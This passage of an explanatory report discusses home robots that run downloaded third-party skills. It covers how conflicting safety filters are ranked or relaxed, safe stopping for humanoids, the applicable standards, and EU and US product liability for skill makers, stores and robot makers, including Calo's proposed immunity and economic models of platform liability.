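| Fixed priority: the person filter comes first, and the shelf filter gives way as little as possible | 0.30 m/s | The robot exceeds the shelf filter's speed by 0.10 m/s |
| Weighted relaxation: a breach of the person filter costs four times as much | 0.28 m/s | Both filters give way, the shelf filter by more |
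| Temporary weakening: the shelf clearance may shrink by up to 10 cm | 0.30 m/s | Both filters hold, with the smaller clearance |

The weighted result comes from minimizing 4(0.30 − u)² + (u − 0.20)². The weakened clearance delays the conflict by only 0.2 seconds, because the person covers 10 cm in that time.

A winner-takes-all system can also use a fixed priority list to pick the winner. According to Chu and colleagues, other systems pick the action that seems safest for the quantity in dispute, or the feature most likely to meet an overall requirement. In each case the robot discards the losing commands, even if it could have partly followed them.

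### A four-legged robot with contradictory rules

Lee, Kim and Ames (2023), in *Hierarchical Relaxation of Safety-critical Controllers*, tested two ways to partly enforce the rule that gives way in a conflict. They gave an A1, a four-legged robot, a 20-second route through two overlapping danger zones. The first zone contained boxes that they assumed were too heavy for the robot to move, so they made avoiding it the higher priority. The second was an area of artificial turf with a lighter box at its center.

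Both methods enforced the first rule strictly. The simpler one let the robot break the second rule for a penalty, and balanced that penalty against leaving the planned route. The hierarchical method first calculated how the robot would move if only the second rule applied. It then searched for a command that obeyed the first rule and had nearly the same effect on the second.

The robot reached its goal with both methods, but it hit the light box with the simpler one and went around it with the hierarchical one. The demonstration used one course, and the outcome depends heavily on the weights, which the researchers chose by running many simulations. When they set the weights too high in simulation, the robot strayed far from its route and had trouble returning.

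Weights become harder to choose as the number of rules grows. With three or more rules in a single calculation, Lee and colleagues found the result too sensitive to the weights to preserve the ranking. They therefore propose handling the rules one at a time in order of rank, so that satisfying a lower rule can't come at the expense of a higher one. For a home robot with 20 skills, this would be much easier to check than 20 weights that all affect each other.

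A ranking can put reaching the goal ahead of safety. *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Srinivasan and Coogan, 2019) guarantees that the robot reaches its destination and relaxes conflicting safety rules as little as possible. On the home robot, this could mean that the tea always arrives, even if the robot has to pass too close to someone on the way. The mathematics works equally well with either order, so it can't show which one is right.

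### Weakening both requirements

In the method of Chu and colleagues, the user gives each feature a normal requirement and a minimum that the system must meet, instead of ranking the features. When two features conflict, a model of the surroundings predicts the effect of possible commands, and a solver looks for the commands that require weakening the requirements least.

This needs a measure of how far the system is from meeting a requirement. Suppose a drone must stay above 5 m for two seconds, and its height is 6 m, then 3 m, then 5.5 m. Its score is −2, because its lowest point is 2 m below the limit. A positive score means the drone meets the requirement with room to spare.

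The researchers tested the method on two simulated drones:

- **Organ delivery.** One feature lands the drone when its battery falls below 40%, and the user allows this threshold to drop to 20%. The other keeps the drone fast enough to deliver an organ on time, and can't be weakened at all.
- **Surveillance.** One feature keeps the drone more than 10 m from a pursuing drone, with a minimum of 2 m. The other keeps it more than 20 m from the edge of the map, also with a minimum of 2 m.

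The experiments used 25 random scenarios for each drone. Each scenario ran four times, twice with weakening and twice with a fixed priority, changing which feature the system preferred. Weakening gave a higher average score across the two requirements in both studies, which isn't surprising because the average penalizes any method that abandons one of them. In the delivery study, weakening's average was still negative, since a drone can't land and keep flying at the same time.

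The worst cases matter more for safety. Weakening always kept the landing feature above its minimum, but it couldn't do the same for the map boundary. The lowest boundary score was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with a fixed priority. If these scores are in metres, the drone ended up about 2 m outside the map with weakening and about 26 m outside with a fixed priority. Sometimes no permitted weakening solved the problem, and the system fell back on one feature's command. Chu and colleagues concluded that their hypothesis of a stronger guarantee had failed, and they recommend a fixed priority for critical functions such as emergency braking.

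Their solver is also slow for a robot near people. It took 0.28 seconds on average, which was fast enough for a drone controller that updates twice a second. In the shelf example, the person would come 14 cm closer while the robot was calculating. The researchers have tested only pairs of features, and three or more could take longer.

When skills conflict, the home robot can weaken constraints that serve comfort or convenience. For example, it can make tea a minute late or bring a half-full cup. A limit that protects someone from a burn should have a fixed priority instead.

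### Who ranks the rules of strangers?

In each of these studies, one team knew all the rules and chose the ranking, weights or minimums. Downloaded skills have no such team, so someone else has to compare their rules.

If developers rank their own rules, each will put theirs first, and the ranking will contain no information. Developers could also inflate weights. With equal weights, the robot in the shelf example would move at 0.25 m per second. If the developer of "Make tea" raised its weight from 1 to 100, the speed would rise to 0.299 m per second, almost exactly the preferred speed for "Make tea". Under temporary weakening, a developer could declare that a requirement cannot be weakened. The organ delivery feature had such a requirement, for a good reason, so only the landing feature's requirements could be weakened.

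The robot maker is better placed to decide, because it controls the runtime and knows how the robot moves. It could ask developers what would happen, and to whom, if the robot broke each rule. It could then rank the outcomes instead of the skills, with injury above damage and damage above delay. In the shelf example, a scald would outrank a broken vase. Ranking a scald against a fall would be harder, since both are injuries and the answer depends on how hot the tea is and how unsteady the person is. A maker that sells its own skills might favor them, which would be easier to spot if it had to publish the ranking.

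Owners know things that the maker can't, such as which relative falls often. They can reasonably decide whether the robot makes tea or tidies up first. They shouldn't be able to rank a vase above a visitor's safety, because the visitor has no say in that choice.

Governments can set rules that apply to everyone, but so far these have mostly been limits. China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on April 1, 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 m per second near people, about half an adult's strolling speed. A fixed limit like this can conflict with keeping a safe distance. If someone walks towards the robot at 1 m per second and it backs away at 0.5 m per second, the gap shrinks by half a metre every second, even in an empty hall. The robot must eventually exceed the speed limit or let the person come too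 close, and the limit alone doesn't determine which.

The law could set the few rankings that almost everyone shares, such as protecting people before property. Makers would still have to rank the other outcomes for their own robots, and owners could choose the order of chores.

### Is stopping safe?

When no command satisfies every rule, stopping breaks a rule too. In the shelf example, stopping satisfies the shelf filter but breaks the person filter. The remaining 20 cm of clearance around the kettle would be gone in 0.4 seconds. Stopping may still be best if the robot's hands are empty, because walking into a stationary robot is usually less harmful than being hit by a moving one.

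Stopping is harder for a humanoid such as Unitree's G1, which has to keep adjusting its legs to stay upright. A Category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors immediately, would make it collapse. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that a walking humanoid without power cannot catch itself or lower itself in a controlled way. A 35 kg robot could then fall on the person the stop was supposed to protect.

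Agility Robotics uses a Category 1 stop on its humanoid robot Digit. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling over. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this kind of stop then removes the power. A two-legged robot therefore also needs a position it can hold with its motors off.

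Sitting is one such position. Agility says Digit 5, which it introduced in September 2026, responds to people by "avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). The choice depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that earlier versions had to work behind barriers and that Digit 5 can work without them. It adds that legged robots are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled robots.

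Safety standards don't yet fully cover such robots. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, while the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around.

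ISO 25785-1, a new standard proposed by Agility, is meant to fill this gap. ISO lists it as a committee draft, so its requirements could still change. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it does not cover homes or medical and rehabilitation robots.

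For homes, ISO refers readers to ISO 13482, its standard for service robots. A revision has reached the final approval stage, and ISO says it covers personal robots and physical contact with people. It doesn't cover medical uses, so "Walking support" could fall outside both standards if regulators treat it as a medical device.

The home robot in the example has wheels and wouldn't fall over, but the person leaning on it might fall if the robot rolls away, goes limp or sits down. It would be safer for the robot to lock its wheels, keep its arm stiff and call for help. Keeping the arm stiff requires either power or brakes that hold it in place.

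The right way to stop therefore depends on the skill. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that industrial teams define approved exit states in advance, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses its authorization to act. Skill developers could do the same. "Make tea" would put the kettle down, "Hand over" would keep its grip, and "Walking support" would hold still until the person let go.

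These exit states can conflict as well. If the robot has to stop while carrying a kettle across the room, "Make tea" requires it to drive to the counter, while "Walking support" requires it to stay where it is. Before starting a second skill, the runtime should check that the robot can stop in a way that is safe for both. If it can't, the robot should leave the kettle on the counter until the person has sat down.

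## Who is liable under current law

Suppose the precautions fail, and "Hand over" gives a neighbor's visiting two-year-old the 80 °C cup that "Make tea" left on the counter. The tea scalds the child's arm and chest. The family could seek compensation from the robot maker, the developers of the two skills, the store operator or the robot's owner.

The main law in the European Union is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Any injured person can claim, so the child's family can do so even though they never bought the robot or accepted its terms. They can recover medical costs, but compensation for pain depends on national law. The owner isn't a manufacturer, so a claim against the owner would depend on ordinary national rules about carelessness.

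### Start date and national laws

The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set that date, one day earlier than the original text. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. Because a skill can be a product in its own right, a robot bought in 2025 could run a skill covered by the new rules. Claims against the robot's maker and the skill's developer would then follow different laws.

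A directive binds private companies only through national laws. By about August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law, twelve other countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress (Reed Smith, 2026, *EU Product Liability Directive*). Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The law passed and applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until a late country's new law applies, its courts will have to use the old one, interpreting it in line with the directive where the wording allows.

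No court has yet applied the new rules to a robot skill, so the answers below are based on the directive's articles and its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the articles but can't override them.

### Is a skill a product?

The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the recitals treat its developer as a manufacturer. A "Make tea" skill made of program code or a trained network should count as a product. It is less certain that other kinds of skill do, because the recitals exclude information, including media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software".

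Half a page of written instructions is hard to classify. It looks like information, but the robot's planner acts on it much as a computer runs a program, and a mistake in it can scald someone just as badly. A recorded motion is also hard to classify. The directive covers digital files that control machinery automatically, but only if they contain what the machinery needs to produce a tangible item. A recorded martial-arts kick doesn't produce one, and lawyers could disagree about whether a recording for making a cup of tea does.

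Whether a text file counts as a product matters more to developers than to the robot maker. A "component" can be anything, tangible or intangible, that becomes part of a product or connects to it. The robot maker could therefore be liable for a defective text file as a component, even if the file isn't a product and its author isn't liable under the directive.

### When a robot is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can learn after the sale, and how other products are likely to affect it. The recitals mention smart homes as an example of the last factor. They also count the foreseeable behavior of children as part of normal use, so the maker cannot dismiss a toddler asking for a cup as an unusual event.

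A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The distributor's document makes users of Unitree humanoids fully responsible, but it couldn't block the child's claim either, because Article 15 bars contract terms that limit a company's liability to an injured person.

The robot maker may argue that the parent should have been watching. Article 13 allows a court to reduce compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom the injured person is responsible, was at fault. A two-year-old isn't responsible for a parent, so on this wording the parent's lapse is the act of a third party and doesn't reduce the child's claim. National law may still let the maker recover some of the money from the parent.

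According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designed "Make tea" to develop unexpected behavior would remain liable if the skill gradually learned to pour faster and caused harm.

### The manufacturer's control

A robot maker's liability for a third-party skill depends on whether the skill was within the "manufacturer's control". A skill is within the maker's control if the maker integrated or supplied it, or authorized a third party to do so or consented to it. The same test applies to updates.

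In an example from the European Union recitals, the maker of a smart television presents it as including a video app, but the buyer has to download the app from another company's website. If the app is defective, both companies are liable. But a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component.

The second part of the definition covers a manufacturer's ability to supply software updates, which nearly every robot maker has. The text does not join the two parts with "and" or "or". A literal reading would give the maker control over every skill on any robot it can update, including skills it has never heard of, and would make the recital about consent pointless. Courts are more likely to adopt a narrower reading, in which the ability to send updates keeps the robot itself under the maker's control.

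The table applies these rules to four versions of the accident. In the first three, "Hand over" should refuse hot objects, but a coding error has switched off its temperature check.

| Version | Robot maker | Skill developer | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in the maker's store | Liable | Liable | Whether listing a skill without review is consent |
| Installed from elsewhere | Liable if the robot itself was defective | Liable | How well a robot must guard against unapproved skills |
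| Shared free by a hobbyist | Depends on how the skill reached the robot | Usually not liable under the directive | What counts as commercial activity |
| Two sound skills that fail together | Probably liable | Possibly not liable | Whether a skill is sound if it ignores likely companions |

### A skill approved in the maker's store

If the robot maker reviewed "Hand over", signed it and delivered it through its own store, the maker could hardly deny consent. The maker and the developer are then jointly liable. If the family loses €100,000, it can collect the whole sum from the maker, which can try to recover some of it from the developer.

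The manufacturer may have given up its right to seek repayment, which it can do by agreement with a small software company. "Small" here means fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The agreement doesn't affect the child's claim. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) reports that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. The German government considered it unnecessary because companies could already make such agreements under contract law.

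The approved version might have worked until an update two months later introduced the error. Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not when the defect comes from software within their control, including updates. If the manufacturer had released a fix that the owner hadn't installed, it would have a better argument, because under the recitals installation by the owner is beyond the manufacturer's control.

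Liability is harder to determine when a maker's store lists skills without reviewing them. The maker hosts the package and sends it to the robot, which looks like consent to its supply and goes well beyond leaving a port open. But the maker could reply that it knew nothing about the skill and merely failed to prohibit it. The outcome may depend on how the store presents its catalogue.

An independent store has much less exposure. Under Article 8, a platform on which consumers buy from traders can be liable in the same way as a distributor, but only if two conditions hold:

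- It presents the skill in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the platform, or a trader under its control, provides it.
- It fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the family's request.

Putting the store's own brand on "Hand over" would be riskier, because anyone who presents themselves as the manufacturer is liable as one.

Many robot makers and developers are outside the EU. For a robot from China, the family could claim from the European importer. For a downloaded skill, it's less clear who the importer is, or whether there is one. The fallback category of fulfilment companies doesn't help much, because it covers businesses that store, pack, address and dispatch goods. Denmark's draft offers another route because, according to Covington, it makes distributors liable for product damage unless they prove they were not at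 fault. Reed Smith notes that this may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter national rules.

### A skill installed from elsewhere

If the owner downloads "Hand over" from the developer's website, the developer is still the manufacturer of a defective product. The robot maker hasn't consented merely by letting owners install outside software.

The family can still argue that the robot was defective. Anyone who sells a robot with arms and an open software interface can expect owners to install imperfect skills, and the law requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products. If a cheap temperature sensor would have let the host runtime stop the handover, the robot was defective from the day it was sold without one. The maker would reply that no robot can protect people from every program its owner might install. The directive doesn't settle how much protection is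 enough.

Installing the skill could also change who counts as the manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market or into service takes on a manufacturer's liability. Product safety law defines which modifications are substantial. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its risk assessment, and must also change or increase the danger.

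A private owner who installs "Hand over" at home shouldn't fall under this rule, because putting a product into service means using it in the course of business. A shop that resells robots with added skills could well become a manufacturer, and so might a care home that installs "Walking support" for its residents. A maker would find it harder to call "Make tea" an unforeseen modification if it had planned for skills involving hot drinks than if it had planned only for dancing.

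### A free skill from a hobbyist

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The license must let anyone see, use, change and redistribute the software.

A skill isn't exempt just because it is free. A company that gives away "Hand over" to promote its other products is still acting commercially. So is a developer who takes personal data in exchange, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free skill that collects video of the owner's kitchen to train a commercial product would probably lose the exemption. Donations are harder to classify because the directive doesn't mention them.

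A hobbyist who keeps the code private can't use the open-source exemption, but may still escape liability, because manufacturers aren't liable for products they never put on the market. Only commercial supply counts as putting a product on the market.

If the robot maker builds a hobbyist's open-source skill into its product, the recitals allow the family to claim from the maker but not from the hobbyist. The same should apply if the maker approves the skill for its store, because the directive treats consent to a component's supply as control. But if the owner copies the skill from a public code repository, the family may have no claim over the skill under the directive. They would then have to show that the robot itself was defective or sue the hobbyist for negligence under national law, and the hobbyist may be uninsured and unable to pay €100,000.

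### Two sound skills that fail together

In the last version, neither skill has a coding error, and both meet their contracts, which contain the 95 °C guarantee and the 45 °C limit from the earlier example. The planner runs them together anyway, and the child gets burned.

The family's best claim is against the robot maker. The family doesn't need to identify a defective component, because it can argue that the robot as a whole lacked the safety people are entitled to expect when it gave scalding tea to a toddler. The maker wrote the planner and the runtime, and could have programmed the robot to compare 95 with 45 before starting the second skill.

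The developer of "Hand over" has a defense, because a component's manufacturer isn't liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the product that contains it. The written limit of 45 °C would be good evidence for this defense. If the developer had left the temperature out of the contract, the defense would be weaker, because a skill that gives objects to people will foreseeably handle hot drinks. Without the limit, the skill may be legally defective even though it passes every test alone. The developer of "Make tea" is in a better position, since people expect tea to be hot.

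The maker could also argue that nobody could have discovered the problem. This defense depends on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the maker knew. Research on dangerous combinations of skills is already public, so the defense would be difficult to use in the case of the tea and the toddler, though it might work for a more unusual interaction among six skills. Covington lists nine countries that have kept the defense, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft doesn't provide it.

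If the owner installed both skills from outside the store on a robot with adequate protections, all three companies might escape liability. Countries may set up compensation schemes for victims in this position, but the directive doesn't require them to.

### Proving what went wrong

The family has to prove that the product was defective and caused the burn, although the companies hold most of the evidence. Once the family has made a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the runtime's log, the contracts of both skills and the store's review records. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

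The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A family would say that giving scalding tea to a two-year-old is just as obvious a malfunction. In the version with two sound skills, the maker could answer that nothing malfunctioned, since every part did what its developer intended.

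In technically complex cases, if the family faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its cause, it only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, without explaining how a neural network works. The defendants can dispute every presumption, and they may also disagree about which product was defective. This is another reason to sue over the robot as a whole, since showing that one of two skills was probably defective doesn't establish a defect in either particular skill.

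### Safety rules for added software

Three other EU laws affect these claims, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect.

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires machines to record changes to their software and to keep a log of safety software versions uploaded after the sale. If a robot lacks a required log, the family can ask the court to presume a defect. The regulation also defines substantial modification more narrowly than the directive's fallback rule. The change must create or increase a danger that the manufacturer did not plan for, and it must require certain kinds of new protective measures. A private person who modifies a machine for their own use doesn't become its manufacturer. However, the regulation excludes many household appliances, and a maker could argue that a tea-making robot is one of them. If that argument succeeded,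 general EU product safety rules would matter more, and they make a similar exception for consumers' own modifications.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers robots and commercially supplied skills. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties start, they must also check the security of third-party components and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which is normally at least five years. Where technically possible, they must supply security fixes separately from new features, so an owner could install a security fix for a "Make tea" skill without changing how it pours. Because the act concerns security, a skill that spills tea can still comply fully.

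The AI Act has stricter rules for AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. These rules are more likely to apply to a network that detects whether a child is reaching for a cup than to the "Make tea" module. Under the 2024 text, they apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 August 2028, so makers should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

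### The same accident in the United States

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the result depends on where the child was burned. The family would probably claim that the robot or a skill had a defective design, and that the companies failed to warn of the danger and were negligent.

In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The family could propose the 45 °C runtime check as the alternative, and a jury would weigh its inconvenience to adults against the burns. Other states use a different test, whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, which may be easier to show here.

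The claim about warnings is weaker because everyone knows that tea can burn, although an owner may not know that "Hand over" gives the tea to anyone who asks. Negligence depends on what each company did. A developer who tested a handover skill only with books and cardigans was arguably careless. A store that promises to test every skill could also be liable for testing badly if people relied on that promise.

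*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury may divide the blame for an accident with an automated machine. A Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged killed a woman standing beside a parked car in Florida. In August 2025, a federal jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, on claims of defective design and failure to warn. Tesla contested the verdict. Like the visiting child, the woman was a bystander who had not agreed to the manufacturer's terms. Many states limit what each defendant pays to its own share of the blame, so a family there may be unable to collect full damages from the robot maker, whereas in the EU it could.

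#### Whether software is a product

The robot's built-in software is easy to treat as part of a physical product. A separately downloaded skill is harder to treat as a product, because strict product liability developed around tangible goods. Courts can extend it to other things that people distribute and use in a similar way.

Two courts in California reached different results about social media in late 2023. A state judge in Los Angeles rejected product liability claims against the platforms but allowed negligence claims. A month later, a federal judge in Oakland examined the platforms' features one at a time and let some of the product claims continue. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida took a similar approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims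 about the ideas it expressed. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

This reasoning fits a scald better than a conversation, because the family would be complaining about how the skill moved a cup, not about an opinion. But these are early rulings by trial judges, and courts in other states don't have to follow them. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue the developers in federal court.

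#### Whether a marketplace is a seller

Courts also disagree about whether online marketplaces are liable for products that other companies sell through them. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that another company sold through its site. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the package. In *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), a toddler had swallowed a battery from a remote control that a third party sold through Amazon. The Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon wasn't a seller because it never held title to the remote, even though it had stored and delivered it.

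A skill store doesn't closely match either case. It has no warehouse, but it may control the listing, payment, review and delivery more completely than Amazon did. The Texas test is also hard to apply to downloads, since developers usually license software and keep the title. A store might also claim protection under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability as publishers of other people's content. The family would answer that it is suing over a machine's movements, and it's uncertain which argument would win.

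When the owner installs a third-party skill, the robot maker's liability depends on how far a manufacturer must anticipate other companies' parts. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn about a part it didn't supply if its product requires the part, the combination is likely to be dangerous, and users probably won't realize this. The ruling covers only maritime law, and a robot doesn't require the "Hand over" skill the way the ships' equipment required asbestos. A family might do better by arguing, as in Europe, that the robot's own design was unsafe.

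A hobbyist who gives a skill away would usually escape strict liability, which applies to people in the business of selling, but could still be liable for negligence. If two skills work safely on their own but fail together, a developer who supplied only one of them is generally not liable for the combination unless they substantially helped integrate their skill into the robot. The developer of "Hand over" might meet that condition by working with the robot maker to adapt the skill to the robot's planner.

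## Whether robot makers should be shielded from liability for third-party skills

If the scalded child's family can sue the robot maker over skills that other companies wrote, the maker may not allow such skills. *Open Robotics* (Calo, 2011), an American law article, predicted this reaction and proposed that Congress shield the makers of open robots from some lawsuits, at least temporarily.

### Calo's argument

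Calo calls a robot open if it has no set function, runs third-party software and has hardware that owners can change. A closed robot, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, does one job with its maker's software. Most robots fall in between.

The case for openness comes from the history of personal computers. People bought them partly for what the machines might do later. Outside programmers supplied new uses, and each new use attracted more buyers. Calo expected the same of robots. In 2010 the company Willow Garage gave its PR2 robot to several research groups, and within months a Berkeley laboratory had programmed one to fold towels.

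The maker of an open robot can't foresee every use, so it can't warn about every danger or design against it. It also loses the defenses of misuse and alteration, because an open robot has no set use and its maker expects people to alter it. iRobot could have raised both defenses when owners sent a Roomba into traffic to re-enact the video game *Frogger*. It may also be hard to tell whether the hardware, the operating system or one of several programs caused an accident.

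Computer makers had similar problems but mostly escaped lawsuits. If a word processor freezes and destroys a term paper, American courts usually limit the customer to what the sales contract allows, because the loss is only financial. That limit doesn't apply to physical injuries. Calo adds that many early users of home robots will be elderly or disabled, so juries will sympathize with them, and that robot makers will have enough money to be worth suing. One or two well-publicized cases could push nearly every serious company towards closed robots. Even before any such case, uncertainty about the law could discourage investors or lead companies to build more limited robots.

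### What the immunity would cover

Under Calo's proposal, neither the owner nor any other injured person could sue the maker of an open robot over an injury that resulted from:

- the use the owner chose for the robot, however ordinary
- "nonproprietary" software that the owner decided to run
- hardware that the owner added or changed.

The immunity would apply to lawful and unlawful uses. If third-party gardening software made the robot break a neighbor's fence, neither the owner nor the neighbor could sue the robot's maker. Calo seems to use "nonproprietary" for any software that didn't come from the maker, so a "Make tea" skill sold by another company would probably count.

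The maker would remain liable for accidents involving its own software on unmodified hardware, and for negligent design of the robot. Skill authors would get no immunity, because they write for a particular purpose and can better anticipate how people will use their work. Congress could end the maker's immunity once the industry matured, and in the meantime owners might carry insurance.

The article words the exception for bad design in two ways. One passage requires the damage to have been "caused entirely by negligent platform design". Another requires the injured person to show that the problem was "clearly related to the platform's design". Suppose a coding error in "Hand over" switches off its temperature check, and the host runtime has no check of its own. The missing runtime check is clearly related to the scald but isn't its entire cause, so the family could sue the maker under the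 second wording but not the first.

### The argument and today's stores

Unitree, OpenMind and Hugging Face all opened their stores to outside developers without this immunity, so fear of lawsuits hasn't kept these robots closed. Robotics and Automation News quotes a prediction, from OpenMind's launch, of "thousands of apps" for humanoids, from nursing to home safety, which is close to what Calo hoped for. But Unitree's skills are still mostly entertainment, which may partly reflect the legal uncertainty that worried Calo. *Liability for Robots I* (2021), an economic analysis of robot accidents, also warns that a badly chosen liability rule could, in the extreme case, end technical progress, though it does not treat this as the likely outcome.

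Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, rejects the immunity Calo proposes and argues that its supporters haven't shown that ordinary liability holds back innovation. Elevators, escalators and the da Vinci surgical robot all survived lawsuits. This is reasonable evidence that litigation needn't destroy an industry, but it would miss any products that companies never launched for fear of being sued.

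Calo's point about foresight is weaker when the maker runs its own store. A maker that has reviewed "Make tea" knows the robot will carry boiling water, and it can find out which other skills are on the same robot. Calo would keep skill authors liable because they know what their software is for, and that reason applies to this maker too. Calo also acknowledges that, to be liable, a defendant only has to foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events.

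Such a maker also has more control than one with the open platform Calo wanted to protect, because it can refuse a skill, remove it or replace it overnight. Calo's article discusses stores in which the platform's owner approves each app, but mainly because the owner might block competitors. The proposed immunity covers software that "the consumer decided to run". It's unclear what the consumer has decided when the store installs an update automatically and the planner chooses which skill to use.

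Calo expected owners to benefit from swapping in a better gripper. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, however, networks that had nearly always succeeded failed in most trials with a new gripper. The immunity would protect the maker even if its robot accepted the new gripper without checking whether the installed skills still worked.

Robot makers are still easier to sue than most software companies, but the gap that worried Calo may also be narrowing. Bexis (2025) describes *T.V. v. Grindr*, a 2024 case in which a federal court in Florida treated a dating app as a product subject to strict liability. The court reasoned in part that whoever is best able to prevent an injury should bear its cost.

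Calo models the immunity on American laws that protect gun makers, websites and makers of small aircraft. The aircraft law is a poor precedent. It bars most suits over aircraft more than 18 years old, though Calo describes it as immunity lasting 18 years. A similar law for robots would leave makers liable for nearly every robot in use.

### A €1,000,000 injury and an author worth €20,000

Leaving the skill's author liable helps the victim only if the author can pay. If "Hand over" causes an injury that costs €1,000,000, and its author has €20,000 and no insurance, the victim collects 2% of the loss.

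The author also has little financial reason to prevent the injury. Suppose the skill has a 2% chance of causing it over its lifetime. A €1,000 temperature check that removes the risk would prevent €20,000 in expected harm but save the author only €400. Economists call people who can't pay for the harm they cause "judgment-proof". Bigger developers would only partly solve the problem. According to eWeek, Unitree hopes to cultivate 100 developer companies with annual revenues above 10 million yuan, or roughly €1.2 million. A single serious injury could cost one of them most of a year's revenue.

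*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) uses a mathematical model to work out when a platform should pay for harm caused by the firms on it. If harmful firms can pay in full, platform liability is unnecessary. If they can't, making the platform liable for the rest gives it a reason to charge firms more and to find and block the harmful ones. The result also holds when the victims are bystanders, like the visiting child. However, the best amount of platform liability may be less than the full shortfall, because a platform that had to cover all of it might spend too much on checking firms.

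Higher charges could drive out safe developers before harmful ones. In the model, charges deter harmful firms first only if those firms gain less from being on the platform than safe firms do. A hobbyist who gives away a safe skill earns nothing from it, so even a small listing fee might make the hobbyist leave while a careless company stays.

Spier and Van Loo (2025) go further in favor of platform liability. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, they call the economic case for platform immunity "unsound", for reasons that include harm to outsiders, wrongdoers who can't pay, and AI tools that make monitoring feasible. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the European Law Institute proposed in 2019 that platforms with "predominant influence" over sellers should bear the same liability as the sellers. A robot maker that approves, signs and updates skills would struggle to deny such influence.

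*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) is more cautious, because sellers may invest less in safety when the platform shares their liability. In Zennyo's model, compulsory platform liability is less likely to benefit consumers if the sellers are judgment-proof. This seems to conflict with Hua and Spier, but the benefits grow when the platform can invest in screening out such sellers. The case for making a robot store pay therefore depends partly on whether its review works. Amazon's reviewers eventually approved every rule-breaking Alexa skill in the Clemson test, so a robot store would need much better checks.

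### Whether liability discourages review

A store may review skills less if reviewing them makes it liable. Buchalter (2026), a law firm, reports that California courts consider how involved a marketplace is in getting a product to the customer. In the EU, approving a skill can likewise bring it within the maker's control.

Suppose the maker runs the store, and reviewing a skill costs €3,000 and cuts the chance of the €1,000,000 injury from 2% to 1%. Review is worth doing because it prevents €10,000 in expected injury costs. The skill's author pays the first €20,000 of any claim, which leaves €980,000.

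| Rule for the store | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review | Cheaper choice | What the victim collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | €0 | €3,000 | No review | €20,000 |
| Liable only for skills it reviews | €0 | €12,800 | No review | €20,000 |
| Liable for every skill it lists | €19,600 | €12,800 | Review | €1,000,000 |
| Liable only if it doesn't review carefully | €19,600 | €3,000 | Review | €20,000 |

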